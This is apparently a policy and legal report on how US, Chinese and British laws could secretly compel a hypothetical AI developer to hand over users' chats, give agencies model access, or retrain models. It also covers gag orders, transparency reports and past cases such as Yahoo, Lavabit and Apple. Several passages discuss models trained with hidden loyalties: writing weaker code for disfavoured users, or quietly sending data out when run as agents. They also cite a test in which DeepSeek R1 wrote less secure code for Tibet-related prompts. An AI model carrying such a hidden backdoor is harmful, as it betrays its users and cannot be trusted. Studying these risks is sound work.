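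Larkfield would almost certainly have to meet the data demand. The ministry could cite the Data Security Law for the six months of conversations and the Cybersecurity Law for the engineers' help in extracting them. Wang Congwei, a partner at a Beijing law firm, told Yang that Huawei "cannot refuse" this kind of request. Unlike Section 702, the Chinese laws do not protect people inside the country from becoming targets. An official looking for a journalist's sources would have to describe the matter as one of national security, which would be easy because the term is so broad.

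The demand for access also fits Chinese law better than American surveillance law. Help under FISA has to serve the collection of communications, whereas China's National Intelligence Law requires intelligence agencies to use science and technology to improve how they screen, combine and analyse the information they have. A language model that sorts through files would help with that work, and Article 14 lets the ministry require "necessary" help.

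The requisition power applies less naturally to a model's weights. It covers communications equipment and premises, and officers must return what they take, which makes little sense for a copy. The ministry might not need to requisition anything, because Article 12 lets agencies form cooperative relationships with organizations and entrust work to them. Larkfield could supply its model under an ordinary contract and still have to keep the arrangement secret.

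No Chinese statute mentions retraining a model, so Larkfield could use Zhong Lun's argument about backdoors and say that the ministry has no power to order retraining. That argument looks fairly weak if the ministry demands a private copy of the model that doesn't refuse requests, because making one involves planting nothing in a customer's system, and officials could describe the retraining as technical support.

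Zhong Lun's argument is stronger against a secret loyalty in the public model, particularly one that reported users' conversations or weakened their code, because that is very close to a backdoor. The ministry would have to rely on the general wording of Article 14, and Larkfield could reply that Article 8 protects its lawful interests, which surely include not sabotaging its own product. That case is respectable on paper, but it is unclear whether Larkfield could get anyone to hear it.

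Political slant in a Chinese AI model can result from published rules rather than a secret order. China's 2023 rules for generative AI require services offered to the public there to uphold "core socialist values". When a Chinese assistant refuses to discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square, the refusal is probably due to these rules, so it is poor evidence of a secret demand. The rules don't require a model to serve the government in ways its users couldn't recognise.

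### What a company could do about a demand

American companies can challenge a directive or a national security letter in court. China's law instead lets anyone report an intelligence agency that exceeds its powers, and requires the authorities to investigate promptly, tell the complainant the result and prevent retaliation. But Tanner found nothing about how to suspend an improper demand while a complaint is investigated, and thought companies might have to complain to the intelligence agencies themselves.

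A rebuttal to Clarke, commissioned by Huawei in 2019, argued that the company could also sue under the Administrative Procedure Law if officials forced it to install spyware. Reynolds reports that the rebuttal cited a public directory with millions of cases in which companies had sought relief from official acts.

Those numbers show that Chinese companies do sue the government, but tax and licensing disputes are weak evidence about secret intelligence requests. The Administrative Procedure Law also bars courts from hearing challenges to acts of state in areas such as defence and foreign affairs, which gives a judge an easy reason to decline a challenge to an intelligence request. The FCC noted that judges must support the Party's leadership, and that China's chief justice has told courts to resist the Western idea of judicial independence.

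As of 2019, Yang had found no public example of a company refusing such a request from Beijing except by leaving China. A partner at a Chinese law firm, who didn't want to be named, said China "does not have such a litigation path." A company might also have trouble finding a lawyer willing to challenge a request in court, since rules from 2016 punish lawyers for statements or actions that officials consider a threat to national security.

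China differs greatly from the United States, where companies also have reasons to comply quietly but can make the government defend its reading of the law before a judge. Judges sometimes reject that reading, and Congress and the public occasionally learn the result. Cory (2026) told the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, that China has no independent court able to review the state's access to data and no transparency rule that would show when it happens.

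### DeepSeek and the evidence so far

DeepSeek, a developer in Hangzhou, became famous in January 2025 for a chat assistant that rivalled American ones at much lower cost. Mondaq's *Navigating uncertainty* lists Australia, Italy, India, South Korea, Taiwan and the United States among the places that quickly restricted it, citing data compliance and national security. Many of these restrictions applied only to government staff and devices, but Italy's privacy regulator acted against the service itself.

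DeepSeek's privacy policy stated that it stored users' information on servers in China and could share it with the authorities to meet legal obligations. This confirms that Chinese officials could use the laws above to demand foreign users' data from DeepSeek, but it doesn't show that they have done so.

American officials have claimed much more. In April 2025 the House of Representatives' select committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported that DeepSeek sent Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company. In June a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations and was sharing user information with Beijing's surveillance apparatus. DeepSeek did not answer Reuters's questions, and the official did not publish the intelligence behind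 the claim.

If the official was right that DeepSeek cooperated "willingly", we can learn little from the case about what the National Intelligence Law can compel. But a company may also volunteer because it expects an order it can't refuse, and an outsider would find that hard to distinguish from cooperation without pressure.

South Korea's privacy regulator found in April 2025 that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts, without their consent, to Volcano Engine, a Beijing cloud company affiliated with ByteDance. DeepSeek said it had used the company's services to improve security and the user experience, and it stopped sending the prompts. The regulator showed that the prompts went to another private company, which Chinese officials could also ask for help, but not that they reached an intelligence agency.

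Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, faced a similar accusation. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 on a White House memo claiming that the company gave customer data to China's military and provided it with technical help for operations against American targets. Alibaba rejected the claim, and the newspaper could not verify it.

The users behind the Chinese police and state security accounts that Anthropic banned were apparently willing to risk exposure by using a foreign company's model, even though Chinese law gave them far more power over domestic developers. They may have thought Claude was better. How useful legal power over a company is to an agency depends on how good the company's models can be.

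None of this public evidence establishes that a Chinese agency has used the National Intelligence Law to make an AI developer hand over chats or change a model. But if one had, the laws make it unlikely that outsiders would see the evidence. Many governments have decided to act without it. *The National Security Internet* (Chander, 2026) describes a growing demand that providers be free of any foreign government's legal compulsion, wherever they store their data. France's cybersecurity agency, for example, requires some cloud suppliers to be immune from non-EU law, which rules out companies under American jurisdiction as well as Chinese.

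### When anyone can download the model

DeepSeek also publishes its model weights, as several other Chinese developers do, so whether it could comply with a demand for users' conversations depends on where the model runs. DeepSeek's app sends every prompt to the company's servers, but a hospital that downloads the weights and runs them on its own computers sends DeepSeek nothing. If the Ministry of State Security ordered DeepSeek to hand over the hospital's conversations, the company would be unable to comply because it would not have them.

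A hosted service also lets the developer treat users differently. Larkfield could give one dissident an altered model while everyone else used the normal one, then switch the dissident back the next day. With published weights, everybody downloads the same file and can check that their copy matches. The developer can't change that file once people have it, although it can release a new version and hope they switch.

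The developer could still have trained harmful behaviour into the model before publishing it. If the hospital lets the model act as an agent with access to files and the internet, a hidden behaviour could in principle send data out. Cutting off the model's internet access would reduce this risk, but it wouldn't protect the hospital against bad advice or weak code.

In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported a result that resembled the second problem. It ran the published weights of DeepSeek's R1 and asked the model for code, varying the description of the customer. The code had severe security weaknesses 19 percent of the time when the description was neutral and 27 percent of the time when the prompt described an industrial control system in Tibet.

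CrowdStrike thought the more likely cause of this pattern was an accident, in which training the model to follow official political views had also taught it negative associations with certain words. One might expect the same pattern if DeepSeek had trained the model to sabotage people the Chinese government dislikes, but CrowdStrike did not conclude that it had. A deliberate saboteur would presumably have wanted a larger and more consistent effect.

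Published weights also let other people change the model. Perplexity, an American search company, released a version of R1 in February 2025 that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided. Retraining might not remove a loyalty that nobody knew about. But an agency would have to order one before release, and anyone who had downloaded the model could keep a copy to examine for years.

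## How far gag rules silence companies and their staff

American gag rules have limits that China's secrecy rules lack. A company can challenge a gag in court, and some gags end. These protections are strongest for NSLs, which obtain the least information, and much weaker for FISA orders and classified work.

### The gag on a national security letter

To attach a gag to an NSL, a senior FBI official must certify that disclosure might endanger national security, interfere with an investigation, interfere with diplomatic relations, or endanger someone's life or safety. The gag bars the company and its officers, employees and agents from revealing that the FBI has asked for records.

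A company gagged under a national security letter may still tell people whose help it needs to comply, and a lawyer who advises it on the request, according to *In re National Security Letter* (2022), a ruling by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. The company needs the FBI's permission to tell anyone else. Everyone it tells comes under the same gag, and the FBI can ask for their names, except the lawyer's.

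The NSL statute sets no penalty for breaking a gag order. The government would have to ask a court to enforce the gag, and the court could punish disobedience as contempt. A separate criminal law allows up to five years in prison for someone who knowingly breaks the gag to obstruct an investigation.

If Larkfield wants a judge to review the gag, it can file a petition or notify the government. After a notice, the government has 30 days to apply for a court order, and it must give specific facts about the harm it expects. The judge must keep the gag if there is good reason to believe that disclosure may cause one of the four harms. Larkfield has to stay silent while it waits. It may never see the evidence, because *18 U.S.C. § 3511* (FindLaw) requires the judge to read the government's submissions privately if the government asks.

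The FBI must also review gags even if nobody challenges them. Under procedures that took effect in February 2016, a gag ends when the investigation closes or three years after it opened, unless the FBI decides that one of the four harms still justifies the gag. EFF points out that this gives each gag at most two reviews. If agents send an NSL after the three-year mark, the FBI reviews its gag only when the investigation closes. A gag that the FBI keeps after review has no fixed end date.

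When the FBI lifts a gag, it may lift only part of it. CREDO Mobile, a phone company, could reveal that it had received an NSL in 2011 and whether it had handed anything over, but not whose account the FBI had asked about. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, could name the account in one of its two NSLs from 2012 but had to stay silent about the other.

Companies can use these rights only if they know about them. IBTimes UK's *FBI forced to clarify 'thousands' of ultra-secretive spy orders after legal blunder* reported that the FBI's letters kept stating an old limit on challenges after Congress removed it in 2015. The Internet Archive, a digital library, noticed the mistake in a letter it received. EFF estimated that the error might have deterred tens of thousands of recipients from going to court.

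### What the courts have accepted

Much of the current procedure comes from *John Doe, Inc. v. Mukasey* (2008), a ruling by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York. An internet company had challenged an older version of the law that required judges to accept a senior official's certification of harm unless the official had made it in bad faith.

The company argued that the gag was a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it happens, which American courts usually treat with great suspicion. The government compared the gag to grand jury secrecy and added that the company only wanted to publish something it had learned by taking part in the government's investigation.

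The judges didn't fully accept either position. They thought the gag covered too narrow a subject to count as typical censorship. But they noted that grand juries inherently need secrecy while NSLs may not, and that the company had taken part in the investigation only because the FBI forced it to.

The court therefore required the government to show a good reason for the gag, and refused to accept a bare assurance from the FBI director. It also suggested the notice procedure, which gives the company about ten days to object, the government 30 days to go to court, and the court 60 days to decide. The judges expected this to cause the government little trouble because perhaps no more than three recipients had ever challenged a gag. With so few challenges, a right to go to court probably does little by itself to make gags rare or short.

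Congress adopted a version of the procedure in 2015. Some people had wanted a judge to approve each NSL in advance, but Congress instead changed how courts review gags, according to the Congressional Research Service.

CREDO and Cloudflare argued that the gag still violated the First Amendment. The Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny, under which the government must show that a restriction on speech is narrowly designed to serve a compelling interest. It upheld the law in 2017, in a ruling it later amended. The judges relied on the law's requirements that officials assess each recipient individually and link the gag to a listed harm, and on the recipient's ability to get a court to review it.

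Court review can lift a gag. The trial judge set aside the gags on CREDO's 2013 letters after finding the FBI's justification insufficient, and the government dropped its appeal.

The Ninth Circuit's *Twitter, Inc. v. Garland* (2023) concerned whether a company could publish how many secret orders it had received. In April 2014 Twitter sent the FBI a draft transparency report on the second half of 2013. It wanted to publish the exact number of NSLs and FISA orders it had received, including "zero" if that was true, or narrow ranges such as 1 to 24. The FBI answered that the numbers were classified. Twitter could tell users that the orders affected only an "infinitesimally small percentage" of them, but it couldn't give the figure.

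Twitter argued that the FBI hadn't properly assessed the harm from this particular report, that the procedure lacked the safeguards courts require for government censorship, and that Twitter's lawyer should be able to read the government's secret evidence. The trial judge first found the evidence insufficient, then changed her mind after reading a more detailed classified statement.

The appeals court also ruled for the government. An FBI official had said in an unclassified statement that exact figures would show foreign adversaries whether Twitter was a safe way to communicate. If Twitter published them, other companies would want to do the same, and an adversary could compare services. The judges found this convincing but wrote that their decision depended "principally" on the classified material.

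They also held that the usual safeguards against censorship didn't apply, because Twitter had learned the information through a confidential government process. The Second Circuit had rejected a similar argument 15 years earlier. In January 2024, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, leaving the disagreement unresolved.

EFF called the decision "a new low in judicial deference" and joined the ACLU in asking the full appeals court to rehear the case. The criticism seems partly fair. The judges did study the evidence, and one of them thought the unclassified part was enough, but nobody who had read the classified part was in a position to argue against it.

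The FBI's reasoning fits the data demand on Larkfield quite well, since a spy would want to know which chat assistants the FBI isn't watching. It fits the other two demands less well. Revealing that an agency had ordered a model without refusals wouldn't tell a spy whether his chats were safe from monitoring. A developer could make that argument in court, but the government could again answer it with evidence the developer couldn't read.

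### FISA orders and classified work

FISA's secrecy rules are simpler and harder to escape. A company must keep an order or directive secret even if no official has certified that disclosure would cause a particular harm. For most types of order, it must also keep any records of its help under government-approved security procedures. It can challenge the secrecy before the surveillance court. But the FBI's review procedures for NSLs don't apply, so Larkfield might have to keep quiet long after the investigation ended.

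Classification adds separate restrictions. Under a 2009 executive order, as the Ninth Circuit describes it, information stays classified for ten years by default, and officials can extend that to 25. To see classified information, a person must have an agency's approval, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know that particular information.

This matters most for work under the Defense Production Act, which has no gag rule of its own. If an agency used classification to keep the work secret, Larkfield could not rely on the NSL statute's 30-day deadline or its list of harms.

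### What the published numbers can show

Until 2014 the government classified even the number of orders a company had received. It relaxed this rule after Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, leaked documents about the agency's surveillance. Congress put the new policy into law in 2015, in section 1874 of title 50 of the U.S. Code.

The law gives a company under a gag four ways to report the orders it receives. It can publish figures every six months in bands of 1,000 or 500, with NSLs, FISA orders for content and other FISA orders listed separately. Or it can publish a single combined total, in bands of 250 every six months or bands of 100 once a year. The lowest band starts at zero. In each format, the company can also report how many "customer selectors", such as email addresses or account names, the orders targeted.

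Suppose Larkfield chooses the combined total in bands of 250:

| What Larkfield received in six months | Orders it can report | Selectors it can report |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, though an older gag still applies | 0–249 | 0–249 |
| One order for one user's conversations | 0–249 | 0–249 |
| 249 orders, each for one account | 0–249 | 0–249 |
| One directive that targets 300 accounts | 0–249 | 250–499 |
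| One order to search the whole system for one email address | 0–249 | 0–249 |
| A Defense Production Act order to retrain the model | Not counted | Not counted |

The number of selectors helps reveal when the government targets many accounts. It doesn't help reveal the search of the whole system, because the company would examine everyone's messages for a single selector and publish the same figures as it would for an order targeting one account.

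The law also makes a company that uses either of the more detailed formats wait 540 days before counting the first FISA order for a new product. Congress presumably wanted to stop adversaries from learning quickly that the government could collect from a new service. Frontier developers often release new products, but an improved version of an existing product doesn't restart the delay.

The main gap in the law is that its figures cover NSLs and FISA orders but leave out Defense Production Act orders, export controls, informal requests and classified contracts. Larkfield could publish an accurate report that didn't mention the access demand or the modification demand. The law doesn't prevent a company from reporting such demands separately if no other secrecy rule applies.

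OpenAI uses the combined format, which is why its range of 0 to 249 reveals so little. A company that has never been under a gag could announce that it has received no orders, so OpenAI's use of a band might be a sign that it has received one at some point, though a cautious lawyer might choose the band even if the company had received none. Anthropic's published counts of requests leave out NSLs and FISA orders.

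Google and Microsoft publish more detail, listing NSLs and FISA orders separately in bands of 500 and giving ranges for the number of accounts affected. Both have reported fewer than 500 FISA orders for content in a half-year but many thousands of affected accounts, so the number of orders is a poor guide to how many people the government is watching.

The government publishes exact totals for the whole country. According to ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), the FBI issued 8,865 NSLs in 2025, fewer than in either of the two previous years. The letters contained 29,203 requests, because one letter can ask about several accounts. The Justice Department told Congress that these requests concerned fewer than 7,500 people, some of whom may have been counted more than once.

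In the same year, the surveillance court issued 278 orders based on probable cause, covering an estimated 606 targets, 49 of them Americans. The number of Section 702 targets, roughly 350,000, was up about a fifth from 2024. ODNI doesn't break these totals down by company or industry, so readers can't tell from them how often the government demands data from AI developers.

### Warrant canaries

Some companies try to get around a gag with a warrant canary, a regularly published statement that the company has never received a certain kind of secret order. A company that receives one stops publishing the statement and hopes readers notice. Reddit's transparency report for 2014 contained a canary about NSLs and FISA orders. Reddit left it out of the next report, in March 2016, and its chief executive told users that his advisers had warned him not to comment either way.

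The legal theory is that the government can order a company to stay silent but can't make it lie, because forcing Reddit, for example, to repeat a false statement would be compelled speech. But a company that removes its canary on purpose is communicating exactly what the gag forbids, and a judge might punish it for that. No American court appears to have ruled publicly on the question.

The Twitter decision makes warrant canaries look riskier. Twitter wanted to state that it had received "zero" orders of a particular kind, if that was true, and the Ninth Circuit accepted that such a statement could show adversaries which services were safe. A company that has never received a gag order is in a better position because no order restricts what it can publish, but its position becomes uncertain once it receives one. Some countries have ruled out canaries by law. In 2015, Australia made it a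 crime to disclose that a warrant for a journalist's phone and internet records exists or does not exist.

Canaries are also hard to interpret. EFF and several partners ran a website that tracked them, but stopped in 2016, partly because companies changed or dropped canaries for reasons unrelated to secret orders. A canary is of little use after its first signal, because readers can't tell whether the company has received one order or a hundred.

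A canary could still cover demands that the reporting bands leave out. Larkfield might state every quarter that it has never changed a model on a government's secret instructions. If the heads of safety, security and training each had to sign, an agency would need all three to lie, and any of them might refuse. But any of them who hadn't been told about an order could honestly sign a false statement.

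### Who inside the company may know

Larkfield's safety team and most of its board play no part in exporting files, so if the data demand came with a gag like a national security letter's, the company's lawyer would probably have to keep the demand secret from them. Larkfield could ask the FBI for permission to tell the directors, but the FBI could refuse.

Under the access demand, even the engineer who exempts the agency from monitoring might not learn who the customer is, because Larkfield could describe the agency as a confidential enterprise account.

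People can be excluded more strictly when the work is classified. Twitter's outside lawyer passed a background investigation, but the government refused to show him the evidence because it decided he had no need to know it. An agency could take the same view of Larkfield's head of safety even if she had a clearance. Companies that do classified work must have a cleared board chair and a few cleared senior managers. The board can formally exclude the other directors from classified information, and then most of the people who are supposed to supervise the chief executive wouldn't know what he had agreed to.

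Keeping employees uninformed can also work against the agency, because a gag rule may not cover what they find out on their own. In *Butterworth v. Smith*, a 1990 case about grand juries, the Supreme Court held that a state couldn't permanently forbid a witness to reveal what he already knew before he testified. The Ninth Circuit used the case to distinguish information that people acquire themselves from information they learn through a secret government process.

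Suppose Larkfield secretly retrains its public model, and a researcher on the safety team notices that it writes weaker code for opposition groups. If she discovered this herself and nobody has told her about the order, the state would have little basis for applying a gag rule to her. She might still be bound by a confidentiality agreement with Larkfield. If she asked her manager about the odd results, the company could tell her about the order and bring her under the gag.

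### Protection for employees who speak up

No American whistleblower law protects an employee who gives classified information to the press. Disclosing classified details of communications surveillance is a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison. Employees who want legal protection have to use official channels, which Congress designed mainly for people who work for the government or its contractors.

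The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 lets employees of intelligence agencies and of their contractors report an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, an official who investigates an agency from within, and then to the congressional intelligence committees. A later law forbids retaliation against contractors' employees who make protected reports.

An engineer at Larkfield would probably qualify if the company had a contract with the agency. If Larkfield was only obeying an order, it might not count as a contractor. The law would then give employees less protection if their company was forced to help than if it had volunteered.

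The exceptions to the gag on a national security letter (NSL) don't mention inspectors general or members of Congress, so an engineer who told either about the request without the FBI's permission would be taking a legal risk. She could safely discuss it with a lawyer. Inspectors general may also be less independent than the law intends. President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025, including the Pentagon's.

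Other federal laws protect contractors' employees who report abuses of authority or violations of law connected with a contract. These laws exclude the intelligence agencies, so they would be more useful to an engineer on an ordinary Pentagon contract than to one working for the National Security Agency. Even the Pentagon engineer could share classified details only with someone cleared to receive them.

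California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), a 2025 law specifically for AI developers, took effect in January 2026. It bars developers from punishing employees who work on serious safety risks for reporting a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to act. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and regularly pass its reports to their officers and directors, which could get a warning to a board that would otherwise not receive it.

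However, the Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. Using Larkfield's model for mass surveillance or to slant answers about an election would rarely fit that definition. The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so an engineer would have to judge whether a secret order was lawful before she knew whether the Act protected her. Even if it did, California can't release her from a federal gag.

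A federal bill would cover more kinds of misconduct. Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. As introduced, it would protect employees and contractors who told regulators, Congress or their own managers about violations of federal law involving AI, or about serious dangers to public safety or national security. An employee who lost her job could complain to the Labor Department and seek reinstatement and back pay. This would help a researcher who had found a secret loyalty through her own tests, but it wouldn't authorise a colleague who had learned of the loyalty from a classified order to reveal it.

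The European Union takes a similar approach. Since August 2026, its whistleblower rules have covered reports of AI Act violations, but they leave national laws on classified information in place. The AI Act itself also doesn't apply to systems used only for national security.

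## Documented cases of secretly compelled assistance

The public evidence about secret demands comes from telephone, email and cloud storage companies, not AI developers. Six cases have enough documents or testimony to show what officials wanted, how the company responded and how the demand became public. The oldest began soon after 2001, and the newest is still before a British tribunal.

### The room on Folsom Street

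In 2003 Mark Klein, an AT&T technician, took charge of a room of fibre-optic equipment in the company's building on Folsom Street in San Francisco. A splitter copied the internet traffic on the cables and sent the copy to Room 641A, a locked room on another floor. According to Boing Boing's *How a retired technician handed EFF the proof of NSA mass spying* (2026), this gave the NSA every byte that passed through. EFF's *Intercepting Communications at AT&T Folsom Street Facility*, a summary of the court testimony, describes the room as NSA-controlled and its equipment as well suited to capturing and analysing large volumes of data.

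AT&T helped with surveillance that President Bush had authorised without a court order. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 Amendments Act of 2007* (2007) describes written requests or directives to companies asserting that the programme was lawful. A company could perhaps have declined, so AT&T's help may have been voluntary rather than compelled. Later lawsuits didn't settle the question, because the government claimed that even the fact of a company's help was a state secret. By October 2007, customers and others had filed more than forty suits, seeking hundreds of billions of dollars in total. The committee proposed immunity for the companies, and Congress granted it in 2008.

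Cohn recalls in *The Whistleblower Who Uncovered the NSA's 'Big Brother Machine'* that Mark Klein, by then retired, took his evidence to EFF on January 20, 2006, about a month after The New York Times exposed the wider programme. The room had therefore stayed secret for about three years. Official oversight was slower than the press. Almost all members of Congress first learned of the programme in December 2005, and the Senate Intelligence Committee didn't see the text of the president's authorisations until October 2007, after repeated requests.

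The arrangement resembles the version of the access demand in which an agency runs Larkfield's model on its own machines. A technician could see the cable entering the room but not what the NSA did with the copies.

### Yahoo's secret lawsuit and PRISM

In 2007, Yahoo received directives under the temporary Protect America Act to help with surveillance of people believed to be abroad. It refused, and in November the government asked the surveillance court to compel it. Yahoo argued that the directives violated its customers' Fourth Amendment right against unreasonable searches. In April 2008, the court held that foreign intelligence surveillance of this kind needed no warrant and ordered Yahoo to comply (ODNI, 2014).

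On May 9 the government asked the court to hold Yahoo in contempt, and the court refused to suspend its order while Yahoo appealed. According to DW's *US threatened Yahoo fines on emails* (2014), the government wanted a fine of $250,000 a day that would double every week. At that rate Yahoo would have owed about $26 million after four weeks and $1.8 billion after ten. On May 14 Yahoo filed a compliance report, and in August it lost its appeal.

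In the appeal ruling, the judges accepted that Yahoo could raise its customers' constitutional rights, even though the customers knew nothing about the case. Larkfield could presumably do the same for its users. But Yahoo had to answer briefs and evidence that the government had filed for the judges alone, and the fine would have made a long fight very expensive.

The public first saw the appeal ruling in January 2009, in a redacted version that omitted Yahoo's name. The government released most of the record, including the contempt motion, in September 2014, after the threatened fine had been secret for more than six years.

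According to ABA Journal's *US threatened $250K daily fine*, officials showed other technology companies documents from the case Yahoo had lost, with the court's permission, to persuade them to hand over customers' information. At the time, those companies' users didn't know that anyone had objected.

The Washington Post reported that the defeat made Yahoo one of the first companies to supply PRISM, the NSA programme that collects communications from online services. PRISM operated at first under the Protect America Act and later under Section 702. The Intercept (2014) lists Google, YouTube, AOL and Skype among the other suppliers. The programme stayed secret for at least five years after Yahoo began to comply. None of the companies disclosed it, and it became public only when Edward Snowden, who worked for a government contractor, leaked documents about it in June 2013.

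Both cases were demands for data. The companies had to hand over messages that their services already carried or stored, as Larkfield would have to do with its user's conversations.

### Lavabit's keys

Lavabit was a small encrypted email service, apparently owned solely by Ladar Levison. On June 28, 2013, the FBI obtained a court order under an ordinary criminal statute for records of one customer's contacts and connections, but not the contents of his emails. The court records conceal the customer's name, but Courthouse News identifies him as Snowden.

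According to the appeals court's opinion, *In re: Under Seal*, Levison then said he wouldn't defeat his own system. He later offered to collect the records himself for $2,000 and deliver them after 60 days, or as his schedule allowed. The government rejected the offer because it wanted the records in real time and couldn't check whether the records he supplied were accurate. It then got a warrant for Lavabit's encryption keys.

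Lavabit used only five key pairs for everyone, so handing over one pair could expose all of its more than 400,000 users. The trial judge thought it reasonable to expect the government to collect only the target's data, even though the keys would let it read far more. Levison gave the FBI an 11-page printout of the keys in tiny, largely illegible type. The judge imposed a fine of $5,000 a day, and two days later Levison provided usable keys and closed the company.

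IVN's *Feds Told Email Service to Hand Over Encryption Keys for Investigation* (2013) reports that the order forbade Levison to discuss the case, on the grounds that the target might flee or destroy evidence. When he closed his email service, he therefore said only that he would not "become complicit in crimes against the American people." A court unsealed the records in October, about three months after the first order.

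The Lavabit case is a useful comparison for a demand for Larkfield's model weights. In both cases, the agency might have a narrow purpose, but what it receives would let it do much more, and the company would have to trust it not to. The case sets a weaker precedent than the outcome suggests. Levison hadn't properly raised his objection to the first order in the trial court, so the appeals court upheld the penalties in 2014 without deciding whether the government can compel a company to surrender its keys, according to Just Security.

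Levison owned his business, so he could also protest by shutting it down in an afternoon. Few AI developers could do the same, because a frontier developer's chief executive would have to explain the closure to investors, thousands of employees and business customers without telling them the reason.

### Yahoo's email scanner

In 2015 Yahoo received another secret demand, and this time it complied without going to court, partly because executives expected to lose again. Menn (2016) reported in *Yahoo secretly scanned customer emails for U.S. intelligence* that the company had built a program to search all incoming mail, across hundreds of millions of accounts, for a set of characters that intelligence officials had supplied. The program stored matching messages so that officials could retrieve them remotely.

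Yahoo's chief executive, Marissa Mayer, and its general counsel, Ron Bell, had email engineers build the program and didn't tell the security team. That team found it within weeks, in May 2015, and at first thought hackers had broken in. The team ended its investigation when it learned that Mayer had approved the program. Alex Stamos, the head of security, resigned. He told his staff that a programming flaw could have let hackers read the stored emails. He mentioned none of this when he publicly announced his new job at Facebook.

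The story came out in October 2016, about 17 months after the team's discovery, because former employees talked to Reuters. The former employees and unnamed officials disagree about what Yahoo built. The officials told The New York Times that Yahoo had adapted its existing scanning systems, and that a court order limited the search to code used by one foreign terrorist organization. The former employees told Reuters that the program was a separate module attached to the core of the servers' operating system, where it was hard to detect or understand (*U.S. Pressed to Disclose Secret Court's Order on Yahoo Email Search*, 2016). They pointed out that Yahoo's filters for child sexual abuse material couldn't search text, and that many employees could see how the spam filters worked.

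The employees' account is more specific and probably closer to the truth. Officials also had a reason to make the work sound routine. Months earlier, in its dispute with the FBI over a locked iPhone, Apple had argued that the government couldn't force it to write new code. But all of the sources spoke anonymously. Even by the officials' account, Yahoo secretly changed software that handled all its users' mail.

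The legal basis is also disputed. *The Yahoo Scan* (emptywheel, 2016) sets out both explanations: Menn described a classified directive, while the Times's sources described an individual order from a surveillance court judge. An individual order would mean a judge had approved searching everyone's incoming mail to find one group's messages. Greg Nojeim of the Center for Democracy & Technology doubted that this complied with the Fourth Amendment if the "facility" under surveillance was Yahoo's whole network. Other specialists thought the court could lawfully order a search for a term instead of an account.

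### Britain's notice to Apple

The United Kingdom has a surveillance power closer to the modification demand than anything in FISA. Under section 253 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the home secretary can give a telecommunications company a technical capability notice, an order to build or keep the ability to help with surveillance. A judicial commissioner, a serving or former senior judge, must approve it. Liberty (2026), a British civil liberties group, describes these notices as secret orders to change a service so that officials can use their investigatory powers. A notice doesn't itself give officials access to anyone's data; according to Computer Weekly, police and intelligence agencies must apply separately to intercept a target's communications.

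Section 255(8) of the Act forbids a company from disclosing that it has received a notice, according to JURIST's *UK withdraws Apple data access mandate amidst pressure from US*.

Apple reportedly received its notice in January 2025. The dispute concerns Advanced Data Protection, an optional iCloud feature that keeps the encryption keys for backups, photos and most other data only on the user's devices, so Apple can't read that data even under a lawful order. To regain access, Apple would have had to redesign or remove the feature. It withdrew the feature from British users in February, but The Record noted that the gag rule would have prevented Apple from saying that a notice was the reason.

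The notice stayed hidden for a few weeks at most. The Washington Post reported it on February 7, and The Times said Home Office sources had confirmed it. Apple challenged the government before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears surveillance cases. The home secretary wanted the lawsuit left off the court's daily list, but in April the tribunal refused and named the parties.

According to Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor*, a court filing showed that the notice would have covered iCloud customers anywhere in the world. American officials objected strongly. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for Americans' data. The Financial Times then reported that the Home Office had issued a new order in September. EFF (2025) noted that this order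 allegedly applied only to British users. The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim that October because circumstances had changed, and Apple filed another in July 2026.

Until November 2026 the government would neither confirm nor deny that any notice existed. Its witness said that ministers and officials had consistently followed this policy, and that an investigation into the press reports had identified no government source. Martin (2026) reported in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* that on November 19 the tribunal rejected the government's case and stated that the government "has given Apple a technical capability notice". According to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), the judges inferred that the government had authorised the briefings behind the newspaper stories. They concluded that official confirmation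 would add little to what hostile actors already knew.

The ruling is more impressive because the tribunal starts from a deferential position. Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026) explains that in 2025 the tribunal had considered itself bound to accept the home secretary's view of harm to national security unless it was irrational or otherwise legally flawed. The procedure may have helped. The judges, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), say they excluded Apple and the campaign groups from a closed hearing, but a lawyer working for the tribunal made arguments there that supported the excluded parties' interests. Twitter had no such advocate when American judges read the classified evidence in its case.

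The tribunal accepted that publishing the notice's contents would damage national security, so they remain secret. It hasn't decided whether the notice is lawful, and expects to hear that question in the first half of 2027. New British users still can't turn on Advanced Data Protection, and existing ones will eventually have to turn it off to keep their iCloud accounts. A government spokesperson said the notice "simply requires" Apple to maintain its ability to help the police and intelligence agencies.

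The gag has also affected US legislators. Senator Wyden and Representative Davidson, the sponsor of the Defense Production Act bill, told the tribunal that Britain had let Apple brief the US vice president, attorney general and their staff but had barred it from discussing the matter further with Congress.

If Larkfield offered British users a private mode whose conversations it couldn't read, a notice might force it to redesign or withdraw that mode. The government would first have to show that an AI developer counts as a telecommunications company. A notice must also serve the Act's surveillance powers, so officials would have little basis for using one to order a model that slants its answers about an election. Apple argues that the government can't use the Act even to regulate the privacy features a company offers.

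### The cases compared

None of these cases involved an AI model, so matching them to the three demands on Larkfield requires judgement. The table matches each case to the demand it most resembles.

| Closest demand | Case | Legal basis | Company's response | Time hidden | How it came out | Anything new built? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
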